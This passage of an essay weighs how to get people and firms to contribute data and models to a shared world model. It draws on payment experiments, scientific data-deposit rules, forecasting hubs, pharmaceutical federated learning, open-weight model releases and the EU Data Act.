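In experiments published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that people offered a small payment did worse than people offered none. They gave Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test, and everyone received a fixed fee for turning up. Students with no further payment answered 28 correctly on average, those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those who earned a whole shekel got 35. Raising the payment to three shekels brought no further improvement. In a second experiment, school pupils collected money for charity from door to door. Pairs who received nothing collected an average of 239 shekels and those promised 1% of the takings collected 154. Those promised 10% collected 219, so even the larger commission did not quite make up for the lost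 motivation.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why payment can reduce motivation. People may partly infer their motives from their behaviour, so someone who is paid for a task concludes that they do it for the money. Or they may feel controlled by whoever pays them, and resent it. Both explanations imply that payment will reduce motivation most for tasks people enjoy or take pride in. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that rewards promised in advance tended to reduce people's later interest in enjoyable tasks, but not in dull ones. Praise tended to increase people's interest.

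A shared world model would involve some tasks that people enjoy and others that they don't. An ecologist may like explaining how a wetland works, and a small fee per explanation could spoil that enjoyment. Few people would check thousands of sensor readings from a wetland for pleasure, so an organiser would have to pay properly for that work.

### An experiment with two tokens

The Gaia Network's designers wanted to pay contributors through entries on a shared ledger, and many blockchain projects propose something similar. *To incentivize or not* (Ballandies, 2022) tested how such payments affect the information people share. The study recruited 150 people in Zurich, mostly students, and 132 completed it. Over four days, they could answer any of 274 questions that a library had about its services. They could also add context to an answer by rating the question's importance, rating the choice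 of answers, or writing a comment.

On the second and third days, participants could earn blockchain tokens, depending on which of four groups they were in:

- one group earned a money token, worth 0.20 Swiss francs, for each answer;
- one earned a reputation token for each piece of added context, with a public leaderboard and voting rights;
- one earned both;
- a control group earned neither.

Ballandies measured accuracy by repeating some questions and checking whether people gave the same answers. The table compares each group with tokens to the control group.

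| Group | Answers, days 2 and 3 | Added context, days 2 and 3 | Added context, day 4 | Accuracy, all four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money token | Many more | No clear difference | Less | Lower |
| Reputation token | More | More | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both tokens | Many more | More on day 2 only | No clear difference | Lower |

Money therefore led people to give more answers. Many participants in the two groups with the money token stopped at about 150 answers a day, the most they could be paid for. People who could earn both tokens gave no more answers than those who could earn only money, and added less context than those who could earn only reputation.

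Ballandies interprets the lower accuracy as crowding-out. But someone who earns 0.20 francs per answer, careful or careless, has a reason to rush even if they are as interested in the library as before. Crowding-out should be clearest on the fourth day, after the tokens had stopped, and the evidence from that day is mixed. The money group added less context than the control group (p = 0.04), but the groups did not differ in how many questions they answered. The accuracy score cannot show which explanation is right, because it averages all four days, including the one before anyone had earned a token.

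On the first day, people who would later receive the reputation token were already adding more context than those who would later receive money, so some of the later gap between these two groups may have been due to chance. Members of the control group received at least 20 francs however many questions they answered, so the experiment compares payment per answer with a fixed fee rather than with unpaid work. An organiser who pays per answer should expect more answers and worse ones, unless the payment also depends on quality.

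### Does payment degrade human data?

On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers produce data for AI by doing tasks that take seconds and pay small sums. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) argues that the money gradually displaces whatever interest the workers had. To maintain quality, the platform then has to pay more and tighten its controls, which makes the work feel even more like drudgery. Workers respond by taking shortcuts, and they can now easily hand the whole task to a chatbot. Breaking tasks into tiny pieces makes the problem worse because workers lose sight of the purpose of the work.

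Their main psychological evidence is an experiment that Mark Lepper and colleagues published in 1973. Nursery-school children who liked drawing either expected a reward for it, received one as a surprise, or received none. In later free play, the children who had expected a reward spent about half as much of their time drawing as the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse than the other children's.

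Santy and colleagues cite Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software as real-world evidence, since unpaid people produce some of the most useful text and code available there. Contributions to some public sites have fallen since chatbots appeared, however. The comparison with data labelling is also limited, because Wikipedia's editors choose subjects they care about, while workers on Mechanical Turk label whatever they are given. Few people might volunteer to compare thousands of pairs of chatbot answers about tax returns.

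Several experiments also contradict the claim that payment lowers quality. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues offered workers on Mechanical Turk bonuses for good work. This improved quality on some tasks but not on others, and the researchers concluded that bonuses help when more effort produces a better result, as in proofreading, and when the bonus is large enough to notice. Johann Laux and colleagues (2024) tested 307 annotators who labelled images. Extra payment improved accuracy, and annotators who had both clear rules and extra payment were the most accurate, at 87.5%.

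Santy and colleagues cite both as examples of the common view that higher pay leads to better work. They cite a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts for the same view, but its findings are closer to their own position. Mason and Watts found that higher pay led workers to do more work but not better work. Workers on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. Workers did better work for less money when they had to finish a whole set of tasks to earn anything than when they were paid for each item.

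These experiments support a narrower conclusion than Santy and colleagues draw. Paying for volume tends to produce volume, while paying for quality can produce quality if someone can recognise it. Quality is easy to recognise in spelling, but hard to recognise in a statement about which risks a person accepts. Their warning may therefore apply better to a shared preference model than to the image labels studied in much of the research on annotators.

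They propose relying less on payment and designing activities that people enjoy. In the ESP Game of 2004, pairs of players produced millions of labels by trying to think of the same word for a picture. But they know of no data-collecting game in machine learning that has lasted. They have more hope for projects like Foldit, in which players work out how proteins fold. If contributors must be paid, Santy and colleagues suggest a surprise payment afterwards, since the surprise reward did the children no harm. A permanent institution could do this only until contributors came to expect the payment.

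Not paying contributors would also affect who takes part. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that individuals and cultures differ in what they find rewarding, so an enjoyable activity may attract some groups and leave others out. This might not matter much for a world model, because an enthusiast's model of a wetland can be as good as anyone's. But a preference model made by people who enjoy answering questions about AI could misrepresent people who don't. Payment could bring in some of them, particularly those who cannot afford to work unpaid.

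The decline that Santy and colleagues describe would take years, and hardly any of these experiments lasted long enough to detect it. The token experiment ended after four days and the first barnstar study after 90. Gallus followed her newcomers for a year, but she tested an award that cost nothing. Most participants had also already agreed to edit an encyclopaedia, join a survey panel or take part in a laboratory study. The experiments therefore give little guidance on how to persuade someone who ignores the first invitation, and none on how to persuade a company to publish a model of its equipment.

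## Observation: how scientists came to share data and models

Structural biologists have maintained the Protein Data Bank for more than fifty years, far longer than any of the experiments on motivation lasted. This shared archive stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, which anyone may download. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and held more than 160,000 by 2020. It records what molecules look like but not what actions would cause, so it covers only part of what a shared world model would need. But its founders also had to persuade competing scientists to hand over work that had often taken years.

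### Deposit as a condition of publication

At first, depositing data was voluntary. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) recounts how Tom Koetzle, who took charge of the archive in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed. By the 1980s, many in the field thought that anyone who published a structure should have to release its coordinates, the positions of its atoms, and almost 200 of them signed a petition. After several years of discussion, the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989 that recommended depositing the coordinates but let authors delay releasing them. Journals then began to require deposit, and virtually all journals that publish such structures now do.

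The guidelines let authors choose whether to deposit the diffraction measurements behind the coordinates. The archive did not require these measurements until 2008. Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013), in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, report that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted between 2011 and 2013 came with both coordinates and measurements. Depositing raw images from electron microscopes was optional, and scientists share these much less often. Berman and colleagues put the proportion at about 4% of the entries made since 2012 in the database of maps built from such images. The size of the image files may explain part of the gap.

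The rule works by tying the contribution to something scientists want. In the example of the 1,000 laboratories, contributing a model left its maker 9.95 worse off. If journals refuse papers submitted without the model, a laboratory will contribute when publishing is worth more than 9.95 to it. Nobody has to raise money for this, and an editor can check compliance by looking for the accession number that the archive issues as a receipt. Scientists also keep their priority, because they deposit the data with the paper that establishes it.

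Scientists deposited 9,250 structures in the archive in 2011, more than in its first 25 years combined. This growth is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* attributes much of the acceleration around 2000 to large projects set up to determine structures in bulk.

Compulsory deposit did not make everyone honest, either. Suspicions that some structures were fraudulent helped prompt the archive's managers to convene a panel of experts, who ran checks on all 70,000 structures for which they had data. New entries now get a report that compares them with the rest of the archive, and many journals want to see it. Some of these checks are possible only because authors must supply their measurements as well as their conclusions. The managers of a shared world model could likewise require a power station's sensor records along with the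 model of the station.

Changing the file format took longer than changing the rule. The original format used the 80-column layout of a punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file. A committee designed a better format in the 1990s, but users resisted it because the old one was easy to read and hundreds of programs depended on it. The archive adopted the new format in 1999, the main software developers agreed to it in 2011, and it became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019. Under Davidad's plan, many fields would adopt a much more demanding language at the same time.

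According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in genome research, journal editors began encouraging scientists in the late 1980s to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank, the American public database. They did so partly because printed sequences took up too many pages and were of little use without a computer. By 1992, at least 36 journals required deposit. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused to require it because he thought such a rule lay outside a journal's authority. Some sequences published in *Nature* took a year or more to reach the public databases.

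Scientists do not always follow even established rules for sharing data. In *Data Sharing*, a study of sequences that were never deposited in GenBank, Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006) wrote that "policies are only as good as their adherence and enforcement." According to *GenBank and PubMed*, they found that 3–20% of articles lacked the accession numbers that the journals required.

### Registering clinical trials

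Medical journals provide a clearer before-and-after comparison. Sponsors of clinical trials could leave disappointing results unpublished, and nobody outside would know the trial had taken place. A public register prevents this by listing each trial and its design in advance. In September 2004, a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, the register had to be free to search and run by a non-profit body, and only ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States then qualified. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

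Drug companies and researchers at first resisted registering trials because they feared extra work and harm to competition (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*). But Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, found that registered trials rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, a 73% increase. A rise this sharp around the deadline is hard to explain except by the rule.

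Japanese figures suggest that much of this was a one-off. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* describes a similar peak around September 2005 on a Japanese register, followed by about two and a half years with fewer than 40 registrations a month. Much of the peak was presumably a backlog of existing trials. From April 2007, applicants for certain government research grants had to register their trials in Japan, but the monthly number stayed below 40 for another year. It began to rise quickly only in April 2009, when new national ethical guidelines began requiring registration.

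Many trials also went unregistered despite the journals' rule. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten of the most influential medical journals were unregistered, and another study in which 39% of a wider sample were apparently unregistered. Registration takes little work, since the standard entry has only 20 fields, but reporting a trial's results takes more and may embarrass the sponsor. A 2007 American law made reporting compulsory for many trials, but *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* notes that many sponsors ignored the law and officials did little to enforce it.

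Drug companies accepted the journals' condition because they wanted their trials in journals that doctors read. Electricity companies have no similar reason to publish information about their power stations. To get the same effect, a regulator would have to require a company to submit a model before granting it a licence or a grid connection.

### Promises to share on request

Many journals let authors state that their data are available "on reasonable request". In 2022, Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak tested these promises by requesting the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. According to *Breaking the silence*, 1,669 authors declined or did not reply, and 123 (6.9%) supplied usable data.

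Smaller studies of clinical trials found the same pattern. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to obtain data from 130 trials, half published before the medical editors began requiring a statement about data sharing and half after. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each half. Five papers included a promise to share data on request, but none of their authors answered. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers 487 trials in three leading journals. Of these, 334 had statements that the data would be shared, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website.

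Some teams had good reasons to refuse. Of the 11 surgical teams that replied and declined, five lacked ethical approval to release patients' data. But the larger problem is probably that authors only have to keep their promise to share after their paper is published. By then, finding and explaining old files takes time, and no editor will learn whether they replied to a request.

A rule can also be too loose about what counts as sharing. *PLOS ONE* has required authors to share the data behind their papers since March 2014 and prefers them to use a repository. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers from the policy's first two years and found that only about 20% of authors' statements pointed to a repository. Authors more often said the data were in the paper or its supplement. An organiser who wants usable models therefore needs to specify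 their form and where to deposit them, and to collect each model before giving the contributor anything in return.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Without such a rule, an organiser can try to build a project that contributors want to join. In April 2020, Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths, cases and, later, hospital admissions. More than 90 groups from universities, companies and elsewhere had taken part by October 2021. The Hub is close to what the Gaia Network's designers wanted from their science hubs, except that teams shared their predictions but not necessarily the models behind them.

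Teams could use any method but had to submit forecasts in a common format, which software checked automatically. A forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, was the number that the team thought deaths had a 90% chance of staying at or below.

The hub first combined the forecasts by averaging the teams' figures for each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median, which limits the effect of a single faulty or deliberately false forecast. For example, if five teams put the 90% quantile for one state at 120, 130, 150, 160 and 900 deaths, the average is 292, far from every team's figure, while the median is 150.

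The hub's organisers evaluated forecasts with the weighted interval score, which averages the results for intervals of several widths. For an 80% interval, the range between a team's 10% and 90% quantiles, the score is

width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it,

and lower is better. A team that predicts 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if there are 170 deaths, while a bolder team that predicts 140 to 180 scores 40. If there are 210, the first team scores 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 and the bolder one 40 + 10 × 30 = 340. Raising the upper end by one death always costs 1 and saves 10 whenever the outcome lies above it, so it is worth doing until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%. That is where an honest team would put the upper end anyway. The score is therefore proper, like Hanson's, although no money depended on it.

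Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths. About two-thirds of the individual models they evaluated did better than a simple baseline that assumed little would change, so many teams put considerable work into forecasts that were less accurate than the baseline.

The hub did not pay teams for forecasts, but it gave them a regular comparison with their peers, a place on the CDC's website during an emergency, and authorship of the joint papers. These rewards attracted many groups, though fewer kept submitting forecasts. Cramer and colleagues could evaluate only 27 individual models whose teams had consistently submitted complete forecasts. Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist whose forecasts of deaths were among the most accurate of 2020, stopped making them that October.

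Participation fell as the emergency receded and researchers returned to their other work. Weekly forecasts also paused in spring 2024, when American hospitals no longer had to report COVID-19 admissions. They resumed under the CDC that November, after the requirement returned. By then the CDC no longer relied mainly on goodwill. In September 2023 it had announced $262.5m in funding over five years for a network of groups working on outbreak forecasting and analysis.

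Losing some teams may not do much harm to a hub of this kind. Spencer Fox and colleagues found in 2024, using past forecasts of influenza and COVID-19, that a combined forecast needed more than three models to be robustly accurate, but that each further model improved it less. One forecast of deaths in Ohio can largely replace another. Contributions to a shared world model would be harder to replace, because a good model of one power station doesn't make up for a missing model of another.

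As with Hanson's rule, forecasts for options that nobody chooses are hard to score. The related COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, asked teams for projections under stated assumptions, such as a certain rate of vaccination. Emily Howerton and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made them unrealistic. After that, the actual number of deaths was a poor test of whether a model was right about the scenario. Teams will still contribute such projections, but it is harder to tell who deserves credit.

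### Climate models and the cost of taking part

Climate scientists have sustained a joint product for much longer. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1% a year, and publish the outputs in a common format. Each centre learns how its model differs from the others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies heavily on the results, so a centre that stayed out would have little presence in the main international assessment of climate science.

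The centres pay most of the cost from their own budgets. Mario Acosta and colleagues reported in 2024 that the project's sixth phase included 190 experiments, covered 40,000 simulated years and produced about 40 petabytes of data. They estimated that one European consortium's simulations alone had emitted the equivalent of 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Every research group that proposes a useful experiment adds to the centres' work but pays little of the cost.

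The organisers responded by limiting what they required. For the sixth phase, a centre had to run four baseline experiments and a simulation of the climate since 1850, and could choose which others to run. The seventh phase has a smaller set of priority experiments for the next IPCC assessment. A shared world model would need a similar limit, especially if its users could request new simulations without paying for them.

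CMIP also has an unintentional version of the problem with false names. Reto Knutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that many of the models share code or descend from a common ancestor. An average that gives each model equal weight therefore counts some ideas several times. Because centres share outputs, someone with a question that no experiment covers usually has to either ask a centre to run another simulation or learn to operate a very large model.

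### Repositories of models that others can run

Biologists have also tried to share models. BioModels, a public repository hosted by the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened in 2005 for mathematical models of processes such as signalling inside a cell. By 2020 it contained about 2,000 models from published papers. Curators had checked about 800 of them by rerunning the simulations and comparing the results with those in the papers.

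Their work shows why a published model is often not yet a usable contribution. In 2021, Krishna Tiwari and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce 455 models from 152 journals:

| Outcome | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Reproduced from the information in the paper | 51% |
| Reproduced after corrections or help from the authors | 12% |
| Not reproduced | 37% |

The failures mostly had mundane causes, such as a missing parameter value or starting concentration, or inconsistent equations in the paper. When the curators wrote to ask about models they could not reproduce, fewer than 30% of the authors replied. These models had passed peer review and consisted of explicit equations. Models that depend on old software or private data are likely to be harder to reproduce. AI tools could now do much of the repair, but they cannot recover with certainty a number that the authors never wrote down.

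Modellers may have a selfish reason to make their work reproducible. In 2023, Sebastian Höpfl and colleagues compared citations for 328 of these models and found that, among those published from 2013 onwards, the reproducible ones had received more. Differences between journals did not explain the gap. Careful groups may also write better papers, so the comparison does not prove that reproducibility increases citations. But researchers say they want citations from sharing more often than any other reward, and an organiser can easily point out this finding to them.

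BioModels also relies on paid curators to do work that authors have little reason to do themselves. The curators confirm only that a model produces the published result. Finding out whether the cell really behaves that way takes an experiment.

### The fear of losing priority to an AI company

Scientists who contribute unfinished models have no published paper to protect their claim to have done the work first. Two disputes in September 2026 made some researchers more cautious about disclosing early work, even to software.

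One concerned an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing method. Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its AI model Claude had discovered the system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

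Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company also said it had not known of research describing the same finding, and that Claude's own contribution was to recognise the enzymes as part of a larger system, according to 张's article in a Chinese science newspaper, *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (2026).

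The other dispute was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent a year studying whether the equations can produce infinite speeds, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September, the day after they released results on related equations, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and did not get an answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone.

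OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company initially said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, it later said that the pair's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly, but Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, says its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

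Neither case shows that an AI company used a scientist's private work, but scientists have an incentive to keep quiet even without a leak. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now have reason to stop "sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". 张 writes that Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, told reporters that AI agents could keep beating scientists to results using only published knowledge.

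The evidence that scientists have begun to share less consists mainly of individual cases. 张 describes Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics in Münster and now uses AI only to check code for errors, after replacing variable names that might reveal the experiment. Samuel Mehr, who studies the perception of sound in Auckland, has forbidden students to upload protected information to commercial language models. Funders including Wellcome have banned reviewers from uploading confidential grant applications. These precautions limit what people give to AI tools, but they do not show that anyone is depositing less data or telling colleagues less.

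Other researchers still discuss their ideas with chatbots. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. According to OpenAI's page on the study, 68% of them used it to develop research ideas. But OpenAI ran the study, and scientists who feared for their ideas were unlikely to enrol. Buckmaster and Alpöge themselves kept publishing, and in November 2026 they released a proof that the equations can break down without any outside force, which OpenAI's solution had needed. But a finished proof carries its authors' names, and Tao was concerned about unfinished ideas.

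This matters most for plans in which scientists would contribute models they are still working on. A version history like the one in davidad's plan could prove who had an idea first, but it could not stop a company with 10,000 agents from finishing the work before that person does.

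## Observation: when firms pool data and release models

Journals can require scientists to deposit their data, but companies can profit from research without publishing it. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the Protein Data Bank holds more than 240,000 structures, of which only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have built large private collections of such structures over decades. Electricity companies, manufacturers and farms also hold private records that a shared world model would need.

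### Why a firm might share what it could keep

A firm may give something away to help sell something else. For example, a maker of soil sensors could publish a good crop model because farmers would need sensors to use it. A firm may share data with competitors if it values access to their data more than keeping its own secret. Customers may refuse to buy what they cannot inspect or run themselves, and a regulator may require disclosure as a condition of doing business. A firm may also want other companies to build on its model or file format, so that the industry adopts a standard the firm already knows well.

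Suppose revealing its data would cost a company 10 in lost advantage, and a model trained on the whole industry's data would be worth 4 to it. The company keeps its data to itself. If it could contribute with only a 10% risk of a leak, the expected cost would fall to 1, and the company would gain 3 by joining.

### Training together without showing the data

Federated learning is a way of reducing that risk. It has four steps:

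- an organiser sends every company the same starting model;
- each company trains the model briefly on its own data, on its own computers;
- each company sends back only the resulting changes to the model's numbers, called an update;
- the organiser combines the updates and returns the improved model, and the cycle begins again.

The updates can still reveal secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone who sees one company's update can tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company trained on a particular molecule. A competitor could use this to work out which drugs the company is developing.

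The companies can prevent this by disguising their updates. Suppose two companies want to change one of the model's numbers by 5 and by 3. They secretly agree on a random number, say 100, which the first adds to its update and the second subtracts. The organiser receives 105 and −97, which add up to 8, the same total as the true updates. In the project that Oldenhof and colleagues describe, the companies also added a second secret number so that the organiser could not read even the total.

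A company that studies the combined model may still discover that somebody used a certain molecule, but not who. That protection weakens if companies join and leave, because a molecule whose traces vanish when one company leaves probably belonged to it. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract under which companies join or leave only in groups. This would be hard to arrange for a world model that anyone could contribute to at any time.

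### MELLODDY

That project, MELLODDY, ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drug companies trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, such as whether a molecule acts on a certain protein or is toxic. The results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. The companies trained one part of the model jointly. Each company also had a private part that predicted the results of its own tests, so it did not have to tell the others what it was testing for.

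All ten companies got better predictions from the joint models. The joint models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% of the gap at estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, so a company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%. Improvements were larger for predictions of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug.

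A gain of 0.01 may still be worth having. The whole project's computing cost $1.19m in the final year, and about 90% of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail, so choosing slightly better molecules could cover that cost. But the companies did not bear the project's full cost. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) reports that the EU and the partner companies put in about €18m. The EU's share supported universities, research centres and small technology companies, while the drug companies contributed mainly their employees' time.

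The public got the findings and much of the software, but not the models. The project's aims included keeping the models private and offering a paid service to the rest of the industry, according to the EU's description on CORDIS, *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*.

Companies that supplied the most data had reason to be dissatisfied with what they got back. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan says that "if you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out", while those who put in a little got more. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's quality is the square root of the amount of data. A company with 64 units has a model of quality 8, and a competitor with 36 units has one of quality 6. If they pool their data, they have 100 units and a model of quality 10. The larger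 company gains 2, the smaller one gains 4, and the larger company loses its lead. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* notes that even the large contributors benefited, which is compatible with Buchanan's complaint.

Shapley values could in principle correct the imbalance, but the disguised updates that protect the companies also prevent anyone from measuring what each one contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues mention a method in which the companies calculate their own scores, though someone would have to check that they did so honestly. The researchers did not expect companies to submit false data, because a company that did so could harm its own model more than the others'. However, each company chose which tests to include, and that risk does not discourage it from holding back its most valuable results.

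The drug company Eli Lilly avoids the problem of dividing credit by dealing with partners separately. Through its TuneLab platform, other companies use some of Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, according to Amsen, but Lilly decides who takes part and had accepted only about 50 by April 2026.

### Protein structures

A more recent project produced larger gains. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda started with OpenFold3, a free model that academics had trained on public data to predict the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The five companies continued its training on more than 20,000 private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available to it. The joint model accurately predicted a larger share of the 1,056 private structures set aside for testing than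 the best public model did, by 10 or 11 percentage points depending on the measure. It also did better than any version trained on only one company's data.

These figures come from Apheris, the Berlin company that organised the project and sells the technology, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the structures are private. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined a second project, with AstraZeneca, to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins, which is better evidence that the companies found the first one worthwhile.

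The companies had to coordinate closely. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how they agreed on a common data format and reserved 80 high-end processors for the same month. No round could begin until all five had finished the previous one, so a 24-second delay per round at one company would have held everyone up for 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Five large companies can manage this level of coordination, but thousands of contributors of all sizes cannot.

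Industry sponsored the project, which built on a public archive and a free model. The companies that took part kept the improved model and own its weights, the numbers that make it up. Human Progress quotes an early report in *Nature* that there were no plans to offer the model to anyone else. Amsen later wrote that the training would improve the public version of OpenFold3 for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the ownership terms that Apheris describes. The public has received the performance figures and a fix for open-source software that kept running out of memory.

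Drug companies are more willing to share new data than data they already hold. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it might be better to "get together to generate data and put it in the public domain" than to attempt more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca belongs to Ligand-AI, which is testing over 2,000 proteins against billions of molecules to build an open dataset. According to EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, Ligand-AI has €29.9m in funding from the EU and €30.2m from industry. New data reveal little about any company's existing drugs. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that companies are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, even for compounds that have failed.

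### Releasing a model's weights

Some AI companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them on their own computers and adapt them. Amazon released Ergo this way on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) explained that customers had asked for control over their AI, including the freedom to customise a model with their own data.

The release also helps to sell Amazon's other products. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can rent Ergo through Amazon's cloud service. A faster version that runs on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Amazon probably gave up little income by releasing the weights. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo solved 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, solved 85%,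 so Amazon could hardly have charged as much as the leading firms do.

Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. The company earns money by hosting and adapting models for businesses and governments, many of which want to avoid depending on an American supplier. Chinese laboratories have released some of the strongest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, outscored Ergo on all three of the common AI agent tests that Amazon highlighted. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented staff.

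The terms of these releases vary. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, allows commercial use but requires very large products to display the model's name, which suggests that Moonshot wants recognition as part of its return. Amazon released Ergo under its own licence, which lets businesses build the model into commercial products, according to Webindia123's *Amazon launches open-weights AI model Ergo for commercial use* (2026).

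Companies that release weights usually withhold the training data and the preference comparisons used to shape the model's behaviour. Competitors could learn from these how to build the next model, and publishing them might expose the company to copyright or privacy claims. Nvidia, a partial exception, has published large training datasets and some preference comparisons, and it sells the chips that other companies need to use them.

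A company may also stop sharing when a model becomes valuable to its own business. Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, its protein structure model, in 2021. In 2024 it at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights confidential, and it now lets scientists download them only for certain non-commercial uses. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports a DeepMind executive saying that the company had to balance access for scientists against its parent company's wish to develop drugs. Isomorphic Labs, the sister company that develops those drugs, has kept the workings of its newest model secret, according to Scientific American.

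### Compulsory access under the EU's Data Act

Governments can also require companies to share data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars, tractors and wind turbines. The manufacturer must give users the data their product generates, free of charge, and must send it to a third party if the user asks. The manufacturer may charge the third party a reasonable fee. A wind farm operator can therefore have its turbines' vibration readings sent to an independent repair company.

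Manufacturers objected that this would expose their trade secrets. In 2023, Siemens, SAP and other companies warned that the draft law would force them to share design data with outsiders. Under the final version, a manufacturer can insist on confidentiality measures and withhold secret data from anyone who does not accept them. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, if it shows that it would very probably suffer serious economic damage. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product.

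For a shared world model, the law would supply data but few finished models. It covers sensor readings but not the results that a manufacturer's software derives from them, such as a forecast of when a bearing will fail. Confidentiality measures are also hard to reconcile with a model that anyone may download. Since the user has to request the data, an organiser would still need to persuade the turbine operator, who may not want a planner to know how often the turbines break down.

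### What an electricity company might contribute
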